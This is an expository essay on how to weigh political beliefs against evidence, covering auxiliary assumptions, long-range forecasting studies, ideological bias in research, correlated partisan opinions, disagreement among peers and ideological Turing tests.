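Failed predictions are easy to explain away because a broad belief about politics seldom predicts anything on its own. Suppose a conservative in 1980 believed that communist systems never reform themselves. To predict that no reformer would lead the Soviet Union, they also had to assume that the Soviet system still worked as such systems normally do, and that party elders would recognise a reformer before promoting him. Philosophers call these extra premises auxiliary assumptions. When the prediction fails, it follows only that the belief or at least one of the assumptions is false. W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that this is true of science in general. In his view, we test claims about the world together, and we can keep any one of them if we change enough of the others.

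Bayes' rule shows how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in the core belief and in the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose the conservative is 80% sure of the core belief and 60% sure of the auxiliary assumptions, and that the two are independent. If both are true, no reformer can take power. Otherwise there is a 50% chance that one will. After Gorbachev's reforms, the conservative should be 62% sure of the core belief and 23% sure of the auxiliary assumptions. A liberal who began 20% sure of the core belief, but agreed about everything else, should now be 9% sure of it and 55% sure of the auxiliary assumptions. Both have reasoned correctly, even though the conservative mostly blames the auxiliary assumptions and the liberal mostly blames the core belief.

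The conservative must still give up some confidence in the core belief each time a prediction fails. If two more predictions failed in the same way, each with new auxiliary assumptions that had seemed 60% likely, confidence in the core belief should fall to 39% and then to 20%. Someone who is still 80% sure after three failures has reasoned badly, even if every excuse was plausible.

Nobody can observe these probabilities in another person's head, but the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test that doesn't need them. He described a theory as a hard core of beliefs that supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He accepted these adjustments if they led to new predictions and some of those came true. He called a theory "degenerating" if its supporters adjusted it only to fit what had already happened.

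In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Le Verrier's two explanations looked equally sensible when he proposed them, and astronomers could tell which was right only by searching for the planets.

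Lakatos's political example was Marxism. In his 1973 lecture *Science and Pseudoscience*, he said Marxism had predicted that workers would grow poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. Marxists explained each failed prediction, but always after the event.

By the same test, neither American account of the Soviet collapse deserves credit merely for fitting what happened. If outside pressure or economic failure makes such regimes reform, it should do so elsewhere too. North Korea has had decades of both without comparable reform, which counts against both accounts in their simplest form. Supporters could add that reform also requires a leader like Gorbachev, but they would then have to say how to recognise such a leader in advance.

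Lakatos set no deadline for a theory to recover, so no one can use his test to decide when to abandon a belief. The test also works only where some of the new predictions can be checked, so supporters of a view about the distant future may have to wait a lifetime for a result.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

Few records could show whether accuracy lasts over decades. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, notes that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to assess. But Tetlock asked some precise questions in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters gave the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year answers became known in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion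 Variables in World Politics*.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters (lower is better). They were slightly ahead at five years and remained ahead over longer periods. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage on the border questions, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Errors on the border questions also grew about two and a half times as fast over time as errors on the nuclear questions. Knowledge that helped in the short run seems to have helped in the long run too, but only on nuclear proliferation.

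The study also tested the excuse that a predicted event nearly happened. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the proliferation specialists' lead grew slightly. The lead remained even when they assumed a wider nuclear arms race in the Middle East.

This evidence for long-range forecasting is encouraging but limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. They admit that people who think long-range forecasting is futile could attribute the success to easy questions in a quiet period, while optimists could have blamed a failure on small samples or untrained forecasters. They describe both camps in Lakatos's terms and complain that neither has said how strong a result would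 change its mind.

The same forecasters also estimated in 1997 the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two rows. That doesn't help in choosing between the groups' estimates for the century, which are almost identical. The century estimates also don't follow in any simple way from the shorter forecasts. If each group had extended its 25-year risk at a constant rate, the specialists would have given about 37% for the century and the others about 55%.

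Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was robust also scored better on these questions than those who thought it was fragile. This doesn't show that their view was right, because they had given nuclear war a lower probability, and anyone who did that would have scored well in a period without one. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the ranking of specialists and non-specialists would also have reversed, with Brier scores of 0.85 and 0.73. Forecasts of proliferation could not have settled the argument about deterrence either, because forecasters' views on deterrence were unrelated to how much proliferation they expected.

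A more recent project compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about the distant future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records on short-range questions. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%.

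By 2025, the answers to 38 of the project's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate on them. The correlations between individuals' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Neither group did better on every subject. On four measures of progress in artificial intelligence, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But superforecasters were closer on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which turned out to be $7.50 per kilogram. They had expected $4.50, and experts had expected $3.50.

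These groups were not political factions, and 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest link. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends, and individual forecasters did no better than the simple rule of predicting no change. Skill at spotting small departures from a trend may have little to do with judging the chance of a catastrophe that would end that trend.

### When the evidence allows several answers

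There is no set date on which we learn what a policy caused, so people usually rely on experts' estimates, which may themselves reflect politics. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, looked for this in published research. They used campaign donations and petitions to identify the politics of 2,471 American economists, and trained a program to predict those politics from phrases in the economists' papers. Given one economist from the left and one from the right, the program correctly identified which was which about 70% of the time.

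The researchers then used the program to place economists from left to right, covering those behind 237 estimates on politically important subjects such as the minimum wage, job training and the productivity of unionised firms. Economists placed further right tended to report results more favourable to conservative policies. When estimates on the same subject were ranked, those from the furthest left and furthest right economists in the sample were about a quarter of the ranking apart.

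One of these subjects is how much people's reported income falls when taxes rise. Economists express this as an elasticity, e, and one standard formula gives the best top tax rate as

1 ÷ (1 + 1.5e).

An elasticity of 0.2 implies a top tax rate of 77%, and one of 0.44 implies 60%. Jelveh and colleagues calculate that the furthest left and furthest right economists who had studied the question can be expected to differ by roughly this much.

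Research findings might have shaped the economists' politics, rather than the reverse. This is less likely because Jelveh and colleagues found a similar link when they predicted politics from only the first half of each economist's papers. They also found no link on subjects with less bearing on policy disputes, such as the value of recreational areas. The program might also have detected people's methods or specialities instead of their politics, which is harder to rule out. When the researchers used only economists whose politics they knew from donations and petitions, they had just 46 estimates, and the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Across 324 versions of the main analysis, 93% of the results were in the expected direction, but only 29% were statistically significant on their own.

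An experiment that gives everyone the same data can rule out some of these explanations. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed one such experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. Seventy-one teams of researchers had used the same international surveys, mostly of European countries, to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the 158 researchers said whether immigration laws in their own country should be tougher or more relaxed.

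The teams produced 1,253 estimates of how support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. These ran from a fall of about 7 points near the bottom of the range to a rise of about 5 near the top. The average was a rise of 1.4 points for teams that favoured immigration and a fall of 1.9 for teams that opposed it. After adjusting for the researchers' experience and academic disciplines, Borjas and Breznau put the difference between the two groups at 8.5 points. About two-thirds of that came from five choices of method, including which countries to study and whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found no effect of ideology, but it had adjusted for choices like these, which would hide any effect ideology had through the choice of method.

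Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, argue that the result depends on how Borjas and Breznau classified disciplines. Four teams were each alone in their category, so adjusting for discipline kept their results from affecting the estimated link with ideology. Those results contradicted the hypothesis, and when they count toward the estimate, the link is no longer statistically significant. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026) quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's finding that the link was indistinguishable from zero in 81 of the 84 versions they tried. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions. Their original paper reported a link in 88% of 883 versions,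 using a looser standard of significance.

Both sides can therefore point to many versions of the analysis that support them, because they made different choices about the same data. The critics seem to have the better case, since the simple averages hardly differ and only nine teams opposed immigration. It is also unclear which answer each team should have wanted, since, as a reader of Stats and Society points out, some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. The experiment is much better evidence that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data than that politics explains the differences.

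Relying on a record from easier questions is risky. In the *Wall Street Journal* survey, Republican and Democratic economists agreed about unemployment but not about growth, which is harder to predict. Someone who checked only their unemployment forecasts would have seen no sign of partisanship. A good record is easiest to build on the questions with the clearest data, where politics has the least room to influence answers.

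### When a record is worth using

A good record on settled questions is evidence about an unsettled one to the extent that the answers to both rest on the same beliefs. Suppose an economist thinks that minimum wages eliminate few jobs, and uses this to forecast employment after several new increases. If the forecasts are accurate and forecasts based on the opposite view would have been wrong, that is a reason to trust the economist's account of the effects of an increase in the 1990s. It is weaker support for their view of an increase far larger than any yet tried, and no support for their view of the Soviet collapse.

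The value of a good record can fall quickly when it is applied to a different period, as an example with invented numbers shows. A listener starts out 50% sure of the economist's claim that minimum wages eliminate few jobs. Each successful forecast is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so after three successes the listener should be 89% sure. The economist's account of the 1990s is correct if the claim is true and labour markets worked the same way then. Otherwise, it has an even chance of being correct. A listener who is 70% sure that labour markets worked the same way should go from 68% to 81% sure of the account after the three forecasts. A listener who is only 20% sure of this should go from 55% to 59%.

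Records also carry over better when the two sets of questions cover similar lengths of time. Suppose one person thinks the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year and another thinks it is 0.2%. Their estimates imply a 63% and an 18% chance of war over the next century, but only 5% and 1% over the next five years, so war probably won't happen in that time on either view. Someone who starts out thinking the two estimates equally likely should be only 51% confident in the lower one after five years without war. Even a perfect record of short-term forecasts about rare disasters is therefore weak evidence about the long run, and weaker still if the risk might change.

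People also need to find out when they are wrong. Tetlock and colleagues expected expertise to improve forecasts only where experts get the feedback they need to turn knowledge into accurate judgements. Someone who forecasts unemployment sees the official figure within months and can correct a mistaken assumption before the next forecast, but nobody can observe how many jobs would have existed without a particular tax cut. Skill at forecasting unemployment may still help someone estimate that number, but mainly if they use the same account of how tax cuts affect employment for both tasks and have revised it when their forecasts failed.

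## Could one side be right about everything?

Many people have no forecasting record, so on unsettled questions they trust their side's general judgement. The philosophers Michael Huemer and Hrishikesh Joshi argue that people should trust it less, because the way political opinions go together would be hard to explain if one side were right about everything. Neither tries to show who is right about any particular issue.

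### Two clusters of opinion

Two issues are orthogonal if a position on one gives no reason to take a particular position on the other. Whether abortion is wrong seems to have no bearing on how high the minimum wage should be, yet someone who knows an American's view on one can often guess the other. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* uses data that Simon Cullen collected from 406 people on MTurk. They rated their agreement with nine claims about abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, policing and business regulation.

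People who thought illegal immigration was a serious problem tended to oppose gun control (a correlation of −0.39). Those who wanted a higher minimum wage tended to think that the police unfairly target African Americans (0.44). For comparison, the correlation between male students' height and weight is about 0.4. If two yes-or-no questions each split the public evenly and their answers had a correlation of 0.4, you could use a person's answer to one to guess their answer to the other correctly 70% of the time.

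In Cullen's data, a single component, roughly a person's position from left to right, also explained 44.2% of the variation in the nine answers. If the answers had been unrelated, no component would have explained much more than a ninth, or 11%.

MTurk workers are not a representative sample, and a single scale may not be enough to describe political opinions. Weeden and Kurzban, whose work Joshi discusses, found that Americans' opinions on race and economics go together, but that both are less closely related to opinions on abortion, marijuana and homosexuality. Opinions on all these issues line up mainly among white Americans with the most education and skills. Joshi replies that immigration, the minimum wage and affirmative action belong to the same group of opinions and still seem orthogonal. An article from Heterodox Academy goes further and says that left-wing or right-wing beliefs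 correlate only among the few people who have learned to think in terms of left and right. This doesn't fit Weeden and Kurzban's finding about race and economics.

### Why the second cluster needs explaining

In *Why People Are Irrational about Politics* (2016), Huemer accepts that truth could explain why one side's beliefs cluster together. If affirmative action is just and abortion is permissible, people who are good at finding the truth will tend to believe both, though neither belief supports the other. But if one camp is right about everything, the other must have reached the wrong answer on every question they dispute, and people who are bad at finding the truth should instead end up with a mixture of right and wrong answers. Huemer concludes that the true set of beliefs is probably neither the liberal one nor the conservative one.

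Joshi compares this to a hard physics quiz on unrelated topics. Physicists would mostly agree because they know the answers. Laypeople would guess, and on seven questions with two options each, their guesses would be spread across 128 possible sets of answers. Fewer than 1% of them would get everything wrong. The physicists could ignore the guesses. But if a second large group gave the opposite answer to the physicists on every question, the physicists would need to explain that pattern, because guessing doesn't produce it.

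Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, calls people "unreliable" if their answers have little to do with the truth, and "anti-reliable" if they consistently give the opposite of the right answer. An anti-reliable stock picker would be as useful to an investor as a reliable one, because the investor could do the opposite. Piovarchy thinks such people are extremely rare. Treating political opponents as anti-reliable would also be odd, because a liberal who thought conservatives were anti-reliable about politics in general would have to become less sure that slavery is wrong on learning that conservatives agree.

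One mistake can still make a person consistently wrong about related questions. Joshi imagines an engineer who thinks the Moon's gravitational acceleration is 2.62 m/s², when it is 1.62, and so miscalculates a landing. Similarly, if the state ought to fund social welfare, a libertarian who denies this will go wrong on health spending, unemployment insurance and housing subsidies. But those three issues aren't independent of one another. Joshi's problem would disappear if the mistaken side's errors on abortion, guns and wages also came from a single source.

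### Looking for a single source of error

Low intelligence is a poor explanation for one side being consistently wrong, since it should lead to scattered mistakes. Distrust of experts is a better explanation, because people who reject a reliable source may go wrong in the same direction. Conservatives are more sceptical of experts on climate change. However, Joshi points out that conservatives' economic views are often closer to those of economists, and that more liberals than conservatives take astrology seriously.

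Joshi's most promising explanation is psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations. In Haidt's surveys, liberals judge mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give considerable weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could argue that these extra concerns mislead conservatives on the disputed issues, even though conservatives get much of morality right. A conservative could argue that liberals miss important truths because they lack these concerns. Either explanation would work if true, but the partisan would first have to show which foundations are the better guide. Joshi also suspects that the surveys exaggerate the difference. One item tests for sanctity by asking whether chastity is an important virtue. Liberals might have shown more concern for sanctity if asked about the environment or wasting food.

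A shared principle might also connect the issues. Liberals could favour a higher minimum wage and affirmative action because they give priority to the worst-off. But whether each policy helps the worst-off depends on separate facts. Someone with the same priority could oppose both, believing that a higher minimum wage destroys unskilled jobs and that affirmative action harms the students it admits. A belief in small government doesn't explain why conservatives would ban abortion. The economist Bryan Caplan proposes that hostility to markets unites the left and hostility to the left unites the right. Hyrum Lewis replies, in *The Myth of Left and Right*, that Caplan has named two dimensions of politics instead of one.

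Religion more plausibly connects abortion and same-sex marriage, so Joshi is willing to treat those two as related. Each connection weakens the argument. But if five separate principles underlie the nine issues, a partisan still has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five.

Joshi advises partisans to become less confident, especially if they firmly hold every view typical of their side. They should look for the evidence their opponents rely on, because each side may be responding reasonably to one-sided information. They can also take less extreme positions, such as supporting a minimum wage of $12 instead of $15, but it would be silly to simply pick four or five beliefs and switch them. The argument doesn't apply to people who already hold a mixture of views, or to libertarians and Marxists who derive theirs from one principle, though they may be wrong for other reasons.

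Huemer recommends scepticism on different grounds in a later post, *Ideology Isn't About Ideas (2)*. He thinks political beliefs, probably including his readers', largely follow personality. But personality doesn't necessarily lead people away from the truth. Joshi reviews some research finding that conservatives react more strongly to threats and other negative things, which could make their beliefs more accurate in a dangerous world and less accurate in a safe one.

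### How truth could form a cluster

Hedden argues in *The Rational Partisan* that one camp could be right about everything without the other being anti-reliable, that is, less accurate than chance. Liberals and conservatives agree that slavery should be illegal, that people of different races may marry, and that the United States should not launch a nuclear strike on Britain, so these questions are not part of political debate. Suppose there are 100 political questions, and one camp is right about all of them and the other about 60. They will disagree only about the remaining 40, and the second camp will be wrong about all of those even though it does better than chance overall.

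This doesn't explain why members of the second camp all make the same 40 mistakes. Hedden explains the shared mistakes with a model based on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting. Some people in the model think for themselves. Each has a better than even chance of getting any given question right, independent of how they do on the other questions and how anyone else does. The rest each pick one of a few opinion leaders at random and copy all of that leader's answers. The leaders also think for themselves, and are no more accurate than the other independent thinkers.

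Hedden lists seven disputed questions, on abortion, guns, wages, immigration, affirmative action, climate change and health care. If independent thinkers have a 60% chance of being right on each, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.6⁷ = 0.028, and the chance of getting all seven wrong is 0.4⁷ = 0.0016. Among 10,000 independent thinkers, the expected numbers are:

| Correct answers | People | Possible sets of answers | People giving each set |
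|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 280 | 1 | 280 |
| 6 | 1,306 | 7 | 187 |
| 5 | 2,613 | 21 | 124 |
| 4 | 2,903 | 35 | 83 |
| 3 | 1,935 | 35 | 55 |
| 2 | 774 | 21 | 37 |
| 1 | 172 | 7 | 25 |
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The typical person gets about four of the seven right. But people who get four right are spread across 35 possible sets of answers, while everyone who gets all seven right has the same set, so the fully correct set is more common than any other single set. Independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth, and any other clusters consist of people who copied a leader.

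Hedden concludes that people who discover they are in a cluster should become more confident that they are right about everything. If there are two clusters and nothing to show which is which, he puts the chance at about 50%, compared with 2.8% for an independent thinker picked at random. The 50% estimate doesn't take into account the sizes of the clusters. If 2,000 people had copied one leader who got four answers right, only about 12% of the people in the two clusters would be right about everything. This is still well above the figure for the whole population, so a weaker form of Hedden's conclusion holds.

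Hedden's advice about individual issues is closer to Joshi's than this suggests. He thinks that confidence in an answer should rise to nearly 100% when the clusters agree on it and fall from 60% to about 50% when they disagree. Someone who learns that two clusters disagree on all seven questions should think that their own seven answers are probably either all right or all wrong. The chance that all seven are right therefore rises, even though the chance that any particular one is right falls.

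On either view, partisans who are 90% sure of every disputed answer merely because their side gives it are too confident. If their side has an even chance of being the right one, they can expect an average Brier penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.25 if they say 50%.

Hedden allows partisans to stay well above 50% confident if they have other evidence. For example, research on employment and arguments about equality and freedom of contract bear directly on the minimum wage, whatever the camps think. People can also ask whether they worked out their views or copied them. But Joshi quotes a 2003 study by Geoffrey Cohen in which people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on their party's position. The participants denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence others, particularly their opponents. Partisans' memories of thinking for themselves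 are therefore weak evidence that they did.

### Testing the model's assumptions

In the model, a typical leader gets about 60% of questions right, so followers should disagree with the truth cluster on about three of the seven questions. But the American camps disagree on all seven. Hedden could answer that he listed these seven because the camps disagree about them, and that the full set is larger. With 18 questions, a typical leader would get about seven wrong, but only about one independent thinker in 10,000 would be right about all 18.

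Making people more competent doesn't solve this. If they were right 90% of the time, it would take 70 questions for a typical leader to make seven mistakes, and about one independent thinker in 1,600 would get all 70 right. A group that small couldn't be either of the main American camps. Hedden accepts that the truth cluster need not be large or prominent, and that it may belong to neither party.

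The assumption of independence also conflicts with Cullen's data. In the simplest version of the model, an independent thinker who is right about guns is no more likely to be right about immigration, so independent thinkers' answers to the two questions would be uncorrelated. Followers, or some other social influence, would have to produce all the correlations that Joshi reports.

Independent thinkers may also be right less than half the time on some questions. The cluster forms around the answers most of them find convincing, so it can include falsehoods. Suppose a convincing but false report circulates about the minimum wage, and independent thinkers are right about it only 40% of the time. If they are still right 60% of the time on each of the other six questions, the most common set of answers will contain six truths and one falsehood. About 2.8% of independent thinkers will give that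 set, and 1.9% will give the fully correct one.

On some questions, most people seem to have done worse than chance. Joshi notes that the public systematically disagrees with economists about trade, profits and employment. If the economists are right, members of the public are less than 50% likely to be right on some of those questions. Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage in the 1990s and most now support it. Unless the right answer changed, the majority was wrong in one of those periods.

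The least realistic assumption is that only the mistaken camp follows a leader. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) cites a study by Levendusky of people whose position on an issue no longer matched their party's. In 53% of cases they changed their position to fit their party, and in 28% they changed party instead. According to another article from Heterodox Academy, self-described conservatives changed sides within about a decade on trade, Russia, foreign intervention, and whether a politician's character matters. Independent thinkers would be unlikely to make all those changes together unless the evidence on each subject had changed at about the same time. Hedden himself mentions a colleague's suggestion that such shifts are a reason to doubt that either party contains the truth cluster.

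People can follow a party without being careless. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* argues that people who want the truth may reasonably trust those who share their values, because those they trust want the same results from a policy and have less reason to mislead them. In Hedden's model, too, followers are as accurate on average as independent thinkers. But if both camps have copied leaders who are 60% likely to be right on each question, each leader has only a 2.8% chance of being right about all seven questions.

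Hedden admits his model is probably unrealistic in many ways. He thinks the main conclusion needs only a large number of independent people who do better than chance on every question. The model shows that being in a cluster isn't automatically a reason to doubt one's views, but it gives Democrats and Republicans little reason to think their own cluster is the true one.

### How much should an opponent's opinion count?

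Whatever explains the clusters, a partisan still has to decide how seriously to take the people in the other one. Suppose that Ann is right about 90% of questions of a certain kind and Beth, judging independently, is right about 60%. On a yes-or-no question, there is a 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% chance that Ann is right and Beth wrong, and a 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% chance of the reverse. When they disagree, Ann should therefore be 36 ÷ (36 + 6) = 86% sure that she is right. The answer depends heavily on how reliable Beth is:

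| How often Beth is right | How sure Ann should be after they disagree |
|---|---|
| 40% | 93% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |

A million opponents who had all copied Beth would add no evidence beyond her own opinion, because they would have made no judgements themselves. Their combined opinion would be powerful evidence if they had thought independently and were even modestly reliable.

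Ann has to estimate Beth's reliability, and the easiest way is to count how often Beth agrees with her. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga uses horse races to show what is wrong with that. Two friends start out thinking that they are equally good at judging which horse won. If they disagree about 20 races, and each is 70% sure of being right about any given one, both will expect to have been right in roughly 14 of them. Each will then conclude that they are the better judge, without checking any results. Elga thinks this is absurd, and that each friend should give both judgements equal weight.

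David Christensen defends a related rule called the independence principle. When Ann decides how much to change her view because Beth disagrees, she should judge Beth's reliability without using her own reasoning about the disputed question. If Beth gets a different total for a restaurant bill, Ann can't dismiss Beth's arithmetic for that reason alone. She can take into account that Beth is tired or has made more mistakes in the past.

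Thomas Kelly objects that this can mean ignoring good evidence. If Ann has weighed the evidence correctly and Beth has not, Ann has a better reason for her conclusion than Beth has for hers, and Kelly thinks that should count. On his view, partisans should go back to the evidence and may keep their beliefs if it really supports them. But people who have misread the evidence will usually feel just as entitled to keep their beliefs.

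### When everything is in dispute

Elga gives the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion and still think that Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and needn't treat her as an equal on that subject.

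Beth can reason the same way about Ann, so both may keep their original views. One could object that Ann is still assuming she is right, only about more questions. If she treated abortion and the related questions as one dispute, she would have to set aside her views on all of them. Elga replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether this makes someone a better judge of ethics is itself an ethical question on which they may disagree. In his view, giving equal weight to equally reliable people then leads to no definite verdict.

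The independence principle determines which reasons Ann should leave out, but it doesn't settle what she should do when none remain. If she should lower her confidence only when she has independent reason to think that Beth is as reliable as she is, she can leave it unchanged. If she may keep her confidence only when she has independent reason to think that she is more reliable than Beth, she should lower it a great deal.

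Elga advises giving the most weight to people who share one's views on related questions, and substantial weight to those who differ on only a few. He adds that everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that most people defer to others less than they should. A partisan who followed only part of this advice might trust allies and ignore everyone else.

His defence of Ann is also harder to extend to a whole party platform. Beth's beliefs about souls bear on abortion, but if the issues are orthogonal, they don't show how well she judges the minimum wage. Ann could reply that Beth is wrong about wages, guns and immigration as well, and so must be a poor judge of politics generally. But then she would face Joshi's question of why Beth's errors all fall on one side. Ann can't answer Joshi just by saying that Beth is a worse judge, because his argument doesn't depend on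 opponents being equally reliable or having seen the same evidence.

Ann and Beth probably agree on enough to test each other's views on the minimum wage. They may accept the same employment figures, and each could say in advance what she expects those figures to show after the next increase. It is much harder to think of a result that both would accept as evidence about whether a fetus has a right to life.

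## How could two worldviews be compared fairly?

Ann and Beth could turn their argument about the minimum wage into a contest by each forecasting employment and checking after a year whose forecast was closer. A contest between two factions needs more people and stricter rules, because the losing side will have more at stake and more ways to explain the result away.

### The rules of a contest

Suppose American liberals and conservatives agree to a contest about economic policy. Each side chooses its own advocates, so the losers can't complain that the organisers gave them a weak team. The two teams should have similar training. If liberal professors faced conservative talk-show hosts, the result would mostly reflect the difference between their professions rather than their worldviews.

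Each team then writes an account of what the other believes and why, and revises it until the other team accepts it as fair. The teams may find that they disagree about less than they thought, or about something else. Each team then nominates the same number of questions, and the organisers may add some drawn at random from a source neither side controls. All the advocates give their probabilities privately, before seeing anyone else's.

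The organisers keep the questions on which the teams' probabilities differ most. Suppose one team gives an event probability a and the other gives it b. If a is right, the first team can expect a lower Brier penalty than the second by

(a − b)².

When two teams give different probabilities for a question, each expects to score better on it, and by the same amount. The expected lead is 0.16 if one team gives 70% and the other 30%, but only 0.01 if they give 55% and 45%. A question to which both teams give 90% can't favour either of them, even if the answer would embarrass one side.

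Before anyone knows an outcome, the teams agree on the exact wording of each question, the source that will settle it, and the scoring rule. Without such terms, a forecast can be impossible to disprove. In November 2010, for example, a group of mostly conservative economists and commentators warned in an open letter to the chairman of the Federal Reserve that the bank's bond purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation". Inflation stayed low for years, but several signatories told Bloomberg News in 2014 that they had not been wrong. Nobody could prove otherwise because the letter gave no date or inflation rate.

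Once the answers are known, the organisers score both teams and publish everything, including the questions they dropped. They should also publish the score that someone would get by answering 50% every time, because a team can beat its opponents and still do worse than that.

### The ideological Turing test

The requirement that each team explain the other's view comes from an idea of Bryan Caplan's. In a 2011 interview, the economist Paul Krugman said that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, replied on Econlib (2011) that this was easy to check. He proposed an "ideological Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if a judge can't reliably tell it from a human. A person passes Caplan's version if supporters of a view can't tell that the person rejects it.

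Caplan proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian among five real ones. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more people than Krugman, arguing that economics students have to learn Keynesian arguments but can get a doctorate without learning libertarian ones. If he was right, the test would partly measure what people had to study. One of his readers similarly argued that people with minority views learn the majority's views just by living among the majority.

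Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a large version of the test in Britain. They asked 600 people on opposite sides of three disputes to give three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. A reason written for the other side passed if people who held that view rated it at least as highly as the average genuine reason, rounded to the nearest whole number.

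| View | Average rating of genuine reasons | Average rating of opponents' imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| For COVID-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Against COVID-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

Brand and colleagues found no evidence that either side of any dispute was better at imitating the other. People who often read about the subject, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. But the test was fairly lenient. The researchers removed insults from the imitations, and turned a remark about "idiots" who fear becoming magnetic into a plain first-person statement of that fear. Non-vegans were also lukewarm about one another's reasons, so a vegan's imitation passed if non-vegans neither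 agreed nor disagreed with it. When non-vegans had to agree with an imitation for it to pass, the vegans' success rate fell from 71% to 32%.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 American experiment that came closer to Caplan's design. In it, 902 people each wrote at least 100 words explaining why they were Democrats or Republicans, but a random half had to pretend to belong to the other party. Another 746 people read 16 statements each and could earn up to $4 for spotting the fakes. Readers from both parties did no better than chance, even on statements supposedly from their own side. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as weak ones.

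*The straw man effect* (Yeomans, 2022) seems to contradict this. Partisans described the most common arguments for and against the Affordable Care Act, and a computer analysis of their language showed that they could imitate their opponents only to a limited extent. Those who knew more about politics described their own side better, but not the other side. Yet participants, like the readers in the 2019 experiment, had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations. In the 2019 experiment, a program did better than the human readers, correctly sorting real statements from fake ones about 70% of the time. Both studies suggest that partisans can fool each other with imitations that differ from real statements in ways few people notice.

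One of Experimental History's readers objected that fooling people is easier when they can't ask questions. A hundred words about abortion and taxes may sound right even if the writer doesn't know how a Republican would answer a follow-up question. In a contest between worldviews, it would be more useful for each team to predict the probabilities the other team will give. The organisers can score those predictions exactly, and a team that can't make them accurately hasn't understood the world-model it is arguing against.

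People may also dislike their own side's arguments, so any such test needs genuine statements for comparison. Econlib describes a 1972 experiment in which hawks and doves wrote statements for both camps. Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawkish statements written by doves as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of the 40 written by other hawks. The 16 rejections alone therefore don't prove that doves had caricatured hawks.

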